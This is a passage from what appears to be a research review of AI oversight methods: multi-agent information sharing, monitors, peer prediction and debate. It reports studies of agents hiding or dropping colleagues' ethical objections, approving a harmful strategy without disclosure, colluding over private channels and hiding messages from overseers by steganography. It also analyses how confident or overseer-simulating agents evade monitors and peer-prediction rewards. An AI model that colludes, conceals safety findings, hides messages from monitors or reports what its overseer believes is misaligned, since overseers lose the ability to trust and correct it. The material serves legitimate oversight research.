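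With full disclosure, both models did nearly as well as a single agent with all the information, so the main obstacle was getting the facts into the discussion. In the structured exchange, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason the leading option might be wrong. Nobody told the agents they had different information. The improvement for Gemini-2.5-Flash may look larger than it is, because the same model scored 55.0 per cent after ordinary discussion on the full set of tasks.

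Other changes helped less. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised their accuracy on the three handwritten tasks to 46.7 per cent, which suggests that they did not fully follow the instruction. Letting them talk for 20 rounds instead of 15 lowered accuracy from 23.3 to 13.3 per cent. Discussion raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three and only 0.6 in groups of seven, although the larger groups worked on a different set of only five tasks. Telling one agent in four to disagree roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy, but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent.

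These results support having an overseer ask agents for their evidence instead of their conclusions, as in the example of the camera and the door. But full disclosure is easy when each agent has only one clue. An agent that has read a million lines of server logs must choose what to pass on, and to choose well it has to guess what the others don't know. The failures in HiddenBench suggest that many models are bad at this.

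### Facts that change on the way

Information can also deteriorate as agents pass it along. Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone, and tried to answer the questions from each version. It answered about 96 per cent correctly at first and under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers at each step would produce the same drop, so no single rewrite needs to lose much information.

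These models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The design also doesn't distinguish between a rewrite that drops a fact and one that changes it. An overseer would want to know which had happened, because a changed fact gives a false answer instead of just leaving the question open. Either can happen without dishonesty, since an agent late in the chain can believe a version that is already wrong.

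### Resetting a confused team

One way to limit such errors is to catch an agent before it acts on them. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) introduces a monitor for this and tests it on a detective game. A "rogue" agent here is one whose mistake makes the whole team fail, whatever its intentions. In one version of the game, an agent named Accuser has a description of the culprit, and another named Intel has descriptions of all the suspects. Accuser asks questions and can end the game at any time by naming someone. In a second version, all the agents know the suspects, and each has three facts about the culprit.

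The monitor looks at the probabilities the model gives to possible next words whenever it writes a suspect's identifier. One of its measures is entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each option. An agent split evenly between two suspects has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is 99 per cent sure has an entropy of about 0.08. Barbi and colleagues trained a classifier on these measures, using earlier games whose outcomes they knew. If the predicted chance of success falls below a threshold, the system restarts the game.

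In the two-agent version, this raised the success rate by 6.1 points for GPT-4o, 10.6 for Llama-3.1-70B and 10.3 for Qwen-2.5-72B. In the second version, the gains were 4.1 to 7.0 points. Barbi and colleagues also tried a fishing game, in which agents share a stock that recovers only if they leave enough fish. Agents can't undo a catch, so the system could only make them repeat their last discussion. Performance in this game improved by up to 20 per cent.

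The monitor detects doubt, so it will tend to miss an agent that is confident and wrong. The camera agent in the vault example put the chance of a frozen feed at about 1 per cent, an entropy of only 0.08 bits. Its "no" would probably pass the monitor, although the team had enough evidence to correct it. An agent that confidently predicts what its evaluator believes would probably pass too.

### Objections that never reach the client

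A team's final product can also hide what some of its members concluded. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, citing experiments on ethics in teams and on private communication between agents.

The ethics experiments in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single models with teams on the same 12 tasks. Two tasks were to write software, and the other ten were to write consulting proposals in situations modelled on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised, such as a bank increasing its profits through discriminatory lending. In the consulting teams, agents with different roles emailed each other, and one of them wrote the proposal for the client.

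A grading model scored the proposals from 1 to 7 on principles in Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Single agents running Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher than teams running the same model. Part of this gap came from refusals, which earned perfect scores and were more common among single agents. After Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters who judged 74 proposals blind also preferred those from single agents, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

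The emails help explain why. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but colleagues with narrow assignments ignored them and then left them out of later emails. They also left out agents that refused to take part, so the agent writing the proposal was less likely to refuse. A client who read only the proposal might never learn that anyone had objected. But an overseer with access to the emails could have read the objections, so they were not latent knowledge.

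One case from the software tasks is closer to misreporting. The team had to build a system that recommends news articles, and one agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had developed a more balanced method, but it approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. The approval was misleading, but nobody asked the second agent what it thought, so it is unclear whether it noticed the conflict and kept quiet or never compared the two methods.

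The results varied by model. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on the consulting tasks and a medical software task, but stayed the same size on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1, for example, scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. Großmann also cautions that the studies he cites define alignment differently, and that none establishes that the agents were fully aligned before they interacted.

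### Who checks the whole system?

Four of the same researchers then looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, using five Claude models. In the main task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000.

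These goals conflict. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 patients to reach 95 per cent. Even if all 27 had sepsis, the cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. The task therefore measures which goal the agents give up.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. Teams of Mythos Preview caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single Mythos Preview agent did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. In consulting proposals, teams of Opus 4.1 followed Claude's constitution clearly less closely than single agents did, and teams of Opus 4.7 somewhat less closely. A developer who tested only single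 agents could not have predicted this pattern.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, found that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Some agents that found a problem ignored it, made excuses for it or treated it as someone else's job.

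They then estimated how much of the safety gap this behaviour accounts for. Across the five models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than teams. When the analysis compared runs that were alike in testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference fell to 3.9 points:

share accounted for = (24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 84%.

Adding testing alone reduced the gap to 18.4 points, adding discovery reduced it to 16.8, and adding attempted fixes produced the rest of the reduction. On this reading, many teams contained an agent that knew about the harm but did not act on it, so an overseer could learn a lot by asking the right agent.

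The 84 per cent figure needs some caution because runs in which an agent tried to fix the program may have differed in other ways too, and each step's contribution depends on the order in which the analysis adds the steps. Sonnet 4.6 also had each run's final score when it read the transcript, which could have influenced its judgement, although it had to support every finding with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviour consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

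The researchers tried several remedies. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did making every coder responsible for safety. A group chat helped only some models. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. Having the manager write a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work also worked better, though less consistently.

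The combination was the most reliable. On the sepsis task, it brought teams of every model back into the range of single agents, including those given an explicit safety reminder. On the news task, it brought teams of most models to within a few points of single agents, but Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind. In the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead alone raised teams above the single-agent score.

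These remedies restored safer behaviour, but not necessarily honest reports. The safety lead seems to have worked largely by getting agents to test the program and fix the faults they found. The specification raised the safety score without leading agents to test more or find more faults, probably by making each coder more cautious. A team with only a specification might therefore build a safer program without being able to tell an overseer any more about its faults.

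### A private channel

Großmann's other main example concerns agents that can talk out of their colleagues' hearing. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, gave groups of agents shared tasks such as assigning software jobs, scheduling meetings and transferring hospital patients. They added a private channel between two agents, without telling them to use it against the others, and measured whether the pair came out ahead:

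advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair

An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by acting differently if the other agents' actions had stayed the same. If the average regret is 0.1 for the pair and 0.3 for the other agents, the pair's advantage is 0.2.

With the private channel, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested. A judge model that read the messages found a clear increase in signs of collusion in only 2 of the 19. Nakamura and colleagues interpret this as mostly hidden collusion. If so, an overseer who relied on reading messages would usually miss it.

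The evidence for that interpretation is weak, though. If the channel had no effect, random variation alone would raise the advantage in nine or ten of the 19 models. Any increase in advantage counted, whereas the judge's score had to rise by a full point on a scale from 0 to 5. An extra channel also lets two agents coordinate better for innocent reasons, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. Großmann writes that private communication can reduce a group's performance, but without instructions to collude, it had little effect on the joint result. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own reward, both measures rose in 15 of the 19 models.

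Agents can also hide messages in a channel that the overseer reads. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and others in which one model had to conceal a message in ordinary-looking text for another to decode. GPT-4 got its messages past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3.5. The models succeeded more often when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked, as copies of one model might.

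### Public and private answers

In the experiments most relevant to honest reporting, each agent gives its view twice, once in private and once in front of the group. In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), agents from nine models first made a decision alone. They then saw ambiguous comments from their peers, announced a public decision and guessed what the others privately thought. Many abandoned a reliable private judgement to join a consensus that the group did not privately support. Revealing the recorded private judgements often corrected the mistake.

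The opposite can happen when one participant keeps repeating a falsehood. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) compares private and public answers after every round, and finds that the other agents came to accept the false claim in private but rarely endorsed it in public. An overseer who read only the discussion would think the falsehood had failed to spread. In the groups that formed a false consensus, the same overseer would wrongly think the agents had been persuaded. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) connects this problem to hidden profiles by recording what each agent believes, what it announces and which clues it shares.

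These studies treat an agent's private answer as its belief. That is reasonable when the pressure comes from peers. *Silent Dissent* (2026) offers some support, finding that agents that gave in to a wrong majority still represented their original premise internally. But a private answer is also a report to an evaluator, so comparing it with the public answer would not expose an evaluation simulator.

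The sepsis experiment could test this more directly. Its transcripts already show which agents saw the program miss patients. After each run, an overseer without access to the transcripts could ask every agent whether anyone had found a safety problem, and the researchers could count the false denials. They could then repeat the test with a safety lead to see whether clear responsibility makes agents more honest about a fault as well as more likely to fix it.

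## Does rewarding agents for agreement bring out the truth?

An overseer who questions several agents can compare their answers even without knowing which one is right. Peer prediction bases each agent's reward on how its report relates to the others' reports. Economists and computer scientists developed it for tasks such as product reviews and student grading, where nobody can check every answer. It appeals for ELK because training could include thefts that no person can label. But agents can also agree by reporting what the overseer will believe, and under several well-known rules this earns more reward than honesty.

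### Why a match is not enough

The simplest rule would pay two agents whenever their answers match. In an example from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005), a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers have a good experience with 85 per cent of good products and 45 per cent of bad ones. A buyer who has a bad experience should conclude that the product is probably bad. But the next buyer still has a 54 per cent chance of a good experience, so the first buyer, if paid only for matching the next report, does better to answer "good". The paper proposed a better rule, the peer-prediction method.

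Their method uses the buyer's report to forecast someone else's report, and then scores the forecast:

score = ln P(other's report | own report)

A report of "bad" produces a forecast that the next buyer will say "good" with probability 0.54, which is what the disappointed buyer believes. A report of "good" raises the forecast to 0.71. The expected scores are

honest: 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69

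dishonest: 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75

so honesty pays better, provided the next buyer is honest too. Whoever runs the scheme also has to know all these probabilities. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) avoids this by asking each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than respondents predicted. If 30 per cent say "stolen" when the average prediction was 10 per cent, that answer earns ln(0.3 / 0.1), or about 1.1. The catch, as Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out, is that the guarantee needs an unlimited number of respondents.

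### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh wanted a rule that works with a few agents and needs no probabilities in advance. Each agent answers many yes/no questions, and some of them overlap with another agent's. For a shared question, an agent's expected pay is

P(same answer on the shared question) − P(same answer on unrelated questions).

The subtraction removes the agreement that two agents would reach without looking at the question.

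Suppose two agents guard many vaults, half of which are missing their diamonds. Each agent sees the true state with 95 per cent accuracy, and their mistakes are independent. If both are honest, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Suppose also that a human watching the videos would believe half the vaults are safe, and that both agents can predict exactly what the human would believe about each vault.

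| What both agents report | Agreement on the shared vault | Agreement on unrelated vaults | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | 0.905 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| Always "safe" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The result of a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| What the human would believe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Always saying "safe" earns nothing, as Dasgupta and Ghosh intended. They prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward, as long as agents treat all the questions alike. But their model assumes that an agent that does not examine the question can only guess. The human simulators in the last row can coordinate on something better than a guess, and they earn about a quarter more than honest agents do.

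Both outcomes are stable. If the human is right about 90 per cent of the vaults and makes mistakes independently of the agents, an honest report matches the human's belief with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. An agent that switches alone, in either direction, therefore receives 0.36. If both agents start out honest, neither gains by switching alone. But if developers train both agents on their combined reward, training can change both at once and reach the outcome with the higher reward. Dasgupta and Ghosh try to prevent collusion by not telling agents whose reports theirs will be compared with, but simulators can collude without knowing this.

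Simulators would earn less than the honest agents' 0.405 if the human believed "safe" for more than about 72 per cent of the vaults, because the subtraction would be larger. They would also earn less if they were worse at predicting the human than at seeing the diamond. With independent mistakes, agents that predict the human's belief with accuracy r earn (2r − 1)² / 2, which is below 0.405 when r is under 0.95. This gives developers another reason to keep the video away from agents that don't need it.

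### The cheap signal

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this weakness is general. Their main example is students grading each other's essays. Reading an essay takes effort, but anyone can see at a glance how long it is and whether it has many grammatical mistakes. Graders can coordinate on these features because they all see the same ones, even though the features may have little to do with quality.

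Their result covers rules that set rewards from the reports alone and don't require advance knowledge of how the agents' signals are distributed. For every such rule, there is a situation in which honest reporting doesn't give everyone the highest reward. The proof takes two signals that the rule can elicit, one of which earns at least as high a reward as the other. The reports don't show which signal the designer wanted, so the one with the higher reward might be the essay's length. If reading also takes effort, there is always a situation in which every grader does strictly better by reporting the signal that takes less effort to observe.

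AI agents can likewise agree by reporting what their overseer probably believes. This is harder to detect than agreement based on an essay's length, because the overseer is usually right. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which human participants reported truthfully and one in which they settled on uninformative answers.

The Bayesian truth serum is less vulnerable to this trick. If every agent gives the human's answer and predicts that all the others will too, the answer is exactly as common as predicted and scores ln 1 = 0. The rule also needs a huge group of agents. An overseer could try to provide one by running thousands of copies of one model, but their observations would hardly be independent.

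### Occasional checks against the truth

The standard remedy is to compare some reports with a trusted source, such as a teaching assistant who regrades a few essays. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that even a tiny chance of comparison with a trusted reporter eliminates equilibria in which everyone guesses. Guessing earns nothing, so any chance of a positive reward makes effort worthwhile. But simulators already earn 0.5, so a tiny chance of comparison will not make them change strategy.

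Suppose the effort of honest work lowers each agent's payoff by 0.005 per vault, and a check scores the agent's answer by its agreement with the true state, again subtracting agreement on unrelated vaults. Before subtracting effort, an honest agent earns 0.45 on a check and a simulator earns 0.40. If the developers give a fixed reward for every unchecked answer and check a fraction p of answers, honesty has the higher payoff when 0.05p is greater than 0.005, which means checking more than 10 per cent. If they use peer prediction for the unchecked answers, agents in a simulating pair each earn 0.095 more per unchecked answer than agents in an honest pair, so honesty has the higher payoff only when the developers check more than about 69 per cent.

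Gao and colleagues proved that this ordering holds beyond the one example. Under fairly natural conditions, adding peer prediction to the checks never reduced the number of checks needed, for any rule of this kind they knew of. Peer prediction has to give a whole group reason to leave an arrangement that suits it, whereas a fixed payment with occasional checks only has to change the incentives of one agent at a time.

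A scheme by de Alfaro and others needs trusted reports only at the top of a tree of graders. Graders in each lower layer earn their reward by agreeing with graders above them. If the top layer has enough reason to be honest, honesty is the only equilibrium at every layer. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the top layer, as a chain of AI judges does on its first judge.

All of this assumes that the trusted source doesn't make the same mistakes as the overseer. Checks by a person who only watches the video would favour the simulators. Useful checks need better information, such as an account from someone who staged the theft or an inspection of the vault. ARC's worst case includes thefts that no such check would uncover.

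### Tests on language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to models that write long answers. One model, the source, answers a question. A separate "expert" model then tries to predict another model's answer, called the target, with and without seeing the source's. The source's score is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

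with probabilities supplied by the expert. If reading the source's answer raises the probability of the target's from 0.2 to 0.4, the source earns ln 2, or 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source loses the same amount. The expert never has to judge which answer is correct, so it can be much weaker than the models it scores.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior probabilities, universal honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward. For large and varied groups, they prove that it is approximately an equilibrium even without a shared prior. Their proofs assume each model has a single private answer, which it reports either unchanged or altered. A model that can also predict an evaluator's answer could report that prediction instead, so Gao and colleagues' objection applies. In the vault example, with an expert whose probabilities are exact,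 honest agents would score about 0.55 bits per vault and simulators 1 bit.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a different score with a similar gap. It tabulates how often two models give each combination of answers and bases the reward on the table's determinant. With two possible answers, this is the product of the frequencies of the two kinds of agreement minus the product of the frequencies of the two kinds of disagreement. Any garbling of a model's own signal lowers the score, except a consistent relabelling such as swapping "safe" and "stolen". But the human's belief is not a garbled version of what the model saw, so reporting that belief can score higher than honesty. In the vault example, the determinant is 0.2025 for the honest pair and 0.25 for the simulators.

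The practical results are better than this theory suggests. Qiu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers and then tried to restore its accuracy. Using a model with only 135 million parameters as the expert, they scored answers from four copies of Llama, one of which was instructed to deceive. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the high-scoring answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more of it than using rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

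They also tested whether the scores could separate honest models from deceptive ones. Direct judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was over 100 times. They suggest that a weak expert relies heavily on the source's answer because it can't solve the problem itself, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more.

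However, the scores did not reliably favour honest answers. When an expert with 360 million parameters scored Qwen2.5-3B, the honest copy beat the deceptive one on 80 per cent of questions. This fell to 53 per cent when Mistral-7B scored copies of itself, and to 44 per cent, worse than chance, when Qwen2.5-3B scored Qwen2.5-7B. In a test of whether scores tracked correct answers, the correlation was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Across areas of mathematics, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80, but for general knowledge it was −0.56. Developers would have to test an expert on questions with known answers before trusting it on others.

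The results also depended on how many participants were deceptive. With Mistral-7B as the expert and four participants, a single deceptive model earned less than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, the deceptive models earned more. The smaller 360-million-parameter expert did better, although its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues exclude collusion from their theorems and call it a problem for further research.

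Most of the deceptive models had been prompted to deceive, but ordinary training on human feedback had taught one to mislead people. The scores could identify that model too. Of these tests, this one comes closest to testing a human simulator, but it mixed the deceptive model with honest ones. A harder test would train every participant to predict the same evaluator, then check whether honest answers still scored higher.

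### Different models, same mistakes

Agreement can also mislead the overseer when every agent is honest. The figure of 0.905 assumed that the two agents make mistakes independently. If they always made the same mistakes, honest reports would earn 0.5, the same as the simulators earn. Whenever the agents were wrong, they would sincerely agree on a falsehood, and peer prediction would reward that agreement in full.

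Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. In another set of 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions they both missed.

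Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here means the level of agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same test.

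Most of these models are old, but later measurements give no sign that the problem has gone away. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, so the group nearly always contained the correct answer, but voting often failed to select it.

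Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models wrongly accept 10 and 5 per cent of false claims, and their errors are independent, they will both accept 0.5 per cent of false claims. A correlation of 0.26 raises this to about 2.2 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts with one kind of probe and found an average correlation of 0.26 between models from different families, compared with 0.36 within a family. Yet false agreement was only slightly lower between families, at 8.9 per cent rather than 9.8, and with another kind of probe it was slightly higher.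 Choosing more accurate models would often help more than choosing more varied ones.

They also propose a check that needs no labels. The overseer asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. On three datasets, between 8 and 37 per cent of what two models jointly accepted was false, after a correction for their tendency to say yes, but the check could prove only 2 to 11 per cent. It misses cases in which both models consistently accept the falsehood and reject the truth. It would often miss errors shared by evaluation simulators for this reason, because a fooled human who believes "safe" also rejects "stolen".

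### What agreement is worth

How much a second agent's report adds depends on how independent the agents' errors are. In the vault example, one report of "stolen" from an agent that is 95 per cent accurate multiplies the odds of a theft by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. A second, independent report multiplies them by 19 again, for a combined factor of 361. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.26, the combined factor drops to about 62. With a correlation of 0.77, as in the forecasting study, it is 24, so the second report adds very little. If the agents are simulators that imitate a human who is right 90 per cent of the time, the combined factor is 9, however many agents there are.

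A report of theft deserves more weight than a report of "safe", as with the many reporters that ARC would train. If two agents with different sensors, questioned separately, both report a theft that the overseer would never have suspected, simulating the overseer's beliefs cannot explain their agreement. They might still share a misconception, or training might have rewarded them for raising alarms. Asking each agent when and how the diamond disappeared would help rule out these explanations, since agents with no common source of information are unlikely to invent the same details.

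## Do debate and other uses of a second AI make answers honest?

Peer prediction rewards agents based on how their reports compare. An overseer can also have a second AI use the first AI's answers or challenge them. Both arrangements are meant to reward honesty even when no human knows the truth.

### Answers that another AI can use

In the largest group of proposals for the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s 2022 prize, a reporter earns a reward when its answers help a second AI with some task. According to ARC, most of these proposals had the second AI guess the predictor's activations. Others had it predict what the sensors would show next, or defend the sensors against tampering.

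The idea improves on a simpler proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. Suppose the diamond is safe in one world and stolen in another, and the video is the same in both. A human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, while a direct translator gives different ones. But a reporter can easily vary its answers without basing them on what happened. It can use the predictor's activations as a random seed to choose among the stories a human would find consistent with the video.

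A second AI with limited computation should find these random stories much less useful than the truth. Suppose it has to predict whether the reading of a weight sensor under the pedestal will change. Being told "The diamond is gone" immediately helps it make that prediction. A random story also contains information, in principle, about the predictor's activations because it depends on them, but extracting that information could take far more computation than the second AI has. The scheme therefore seems to favour the direct translator.

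But in ARC's counterexample, the two AIs share information through false answers, and consistency requirements don't prevent this where the video leaves a question open. The video often leaves open whether someone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter may have a reason to give a false answer to the question that matters most to the overseer.

### The rules of debate

Debate rewards the second AI for opposing the first. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two agents take turns making a limited number of short statements about a question. A human then decides which agent gave more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent wins exactly what the other loses, and the agents learn by playing against copies of themselves.

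The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar must defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. If one agent claims that the diamond is safe, the other can point to a single frame in which a reflection should have moved but didn't, and the judge needs to check only that frame.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge has to read. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit of m logic gates. The first debater writes down the value of every gate, and the second names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of that gate, its output and its two inputs, which takes

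log₂ m + 3 bits.

For a million gates this is about 23 bits. If the final answer is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong, so an honest opponent can always win. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which guarantees that the opponent finds the faulty gate.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters may know that an argument contains a mistake without being able to find it. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, after it had come up in practice debates. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. At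 least one of the claims about the ranges is false, but to identify it the honest debater would have to factor the number, which no known method can do efficiently.

Prover-estimator debate lets the honest side be unsure. A prover divides its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, states whether it is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim in turn. A human judges the last one. In that round, the prover's reward is

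a × (v − p)

where p is the estimator's probability and v is 1 if the human finds the subclaim true and 0 otherwise. The value of a is 1 if the prover called p too low, −1 if it called p too high, and 0 if it accepted p. The estimator receives the opposite reward. Earlier rounds use a similar formula to check the estimator's probabilities against each other.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one at random and calls its probability too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average reward is zero. The prover no longer gains by hiding the flaw, because the estimator can keep that average at zero without finding it.

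An honest prover can lose this game if its argument is too sensitive to errors in its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4. If only 50 out of 99 do, one mistaken study would overturn the claim, and ρ is 50. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, including true ones, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated false ones.

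This bias would probably suit the owner of the SmartVault. A proof that the diamond is safe because all 50 locks held has a ρ of 50, so the protocol might reject it. A proof that the vault failed because one particular lock was open has a ρ of 1, since only a mistake about that lock could overturn it.

The guarantee has other limits. It holds on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover it faces. In the proof, the estimator's computation can also grow with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised their definition of stability in 2026 because the main theorem was false under the original one.

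Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove some of these limits with a simpler game. The first debater divides a claim into subclaims and states which are true. The second either shows that the argument is too sensitive, and wins, or picks a subclaim to pursue. Suppose the first debater falsely claims that most papers support some method, and states that two thirds of them do. At most half really do, so at least a sixth of all the papers are misreported. An opponent who picks at random from the supposed two thirds therefore finds a false claim with probability

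(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

A debate three levels deep has at least a 1 in 64 chance of following false claims all the way down, so about 190 repetitions would expose the lie with 95 per cent probability. With 99 papers or other pieces of evidence at each level, checking everything would require examining nearly a million items. Honesty is each debater's best strategy in this game whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, with access to people's verdicts but no information about how they reach them.

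### Debates with weaker judges

By 2024, experiments had found that debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, and helped less or not at all when the judge could see everything. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judge accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points after models practised debating against copies of themselves.

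More recent work has studied when debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge solutions to programming and logic problems. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI defends its solution and nobody criticises it. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no clear difference in the other two.

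In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In ELK, a critic with access to the predictor's knowledge would easily meet the first condition, but the judge could not meet the second if it had no way to check the critic's claim that a theft had occurred.

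Debate may help human judges more than AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. It didn't improve when a single AI argued for one side instead. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although that drop could be due to chance.

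People did improve, but they remained far from reliable, since guessing would give 50 per cent. Carro and colleagues also arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic, which left a lot of room for correction. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

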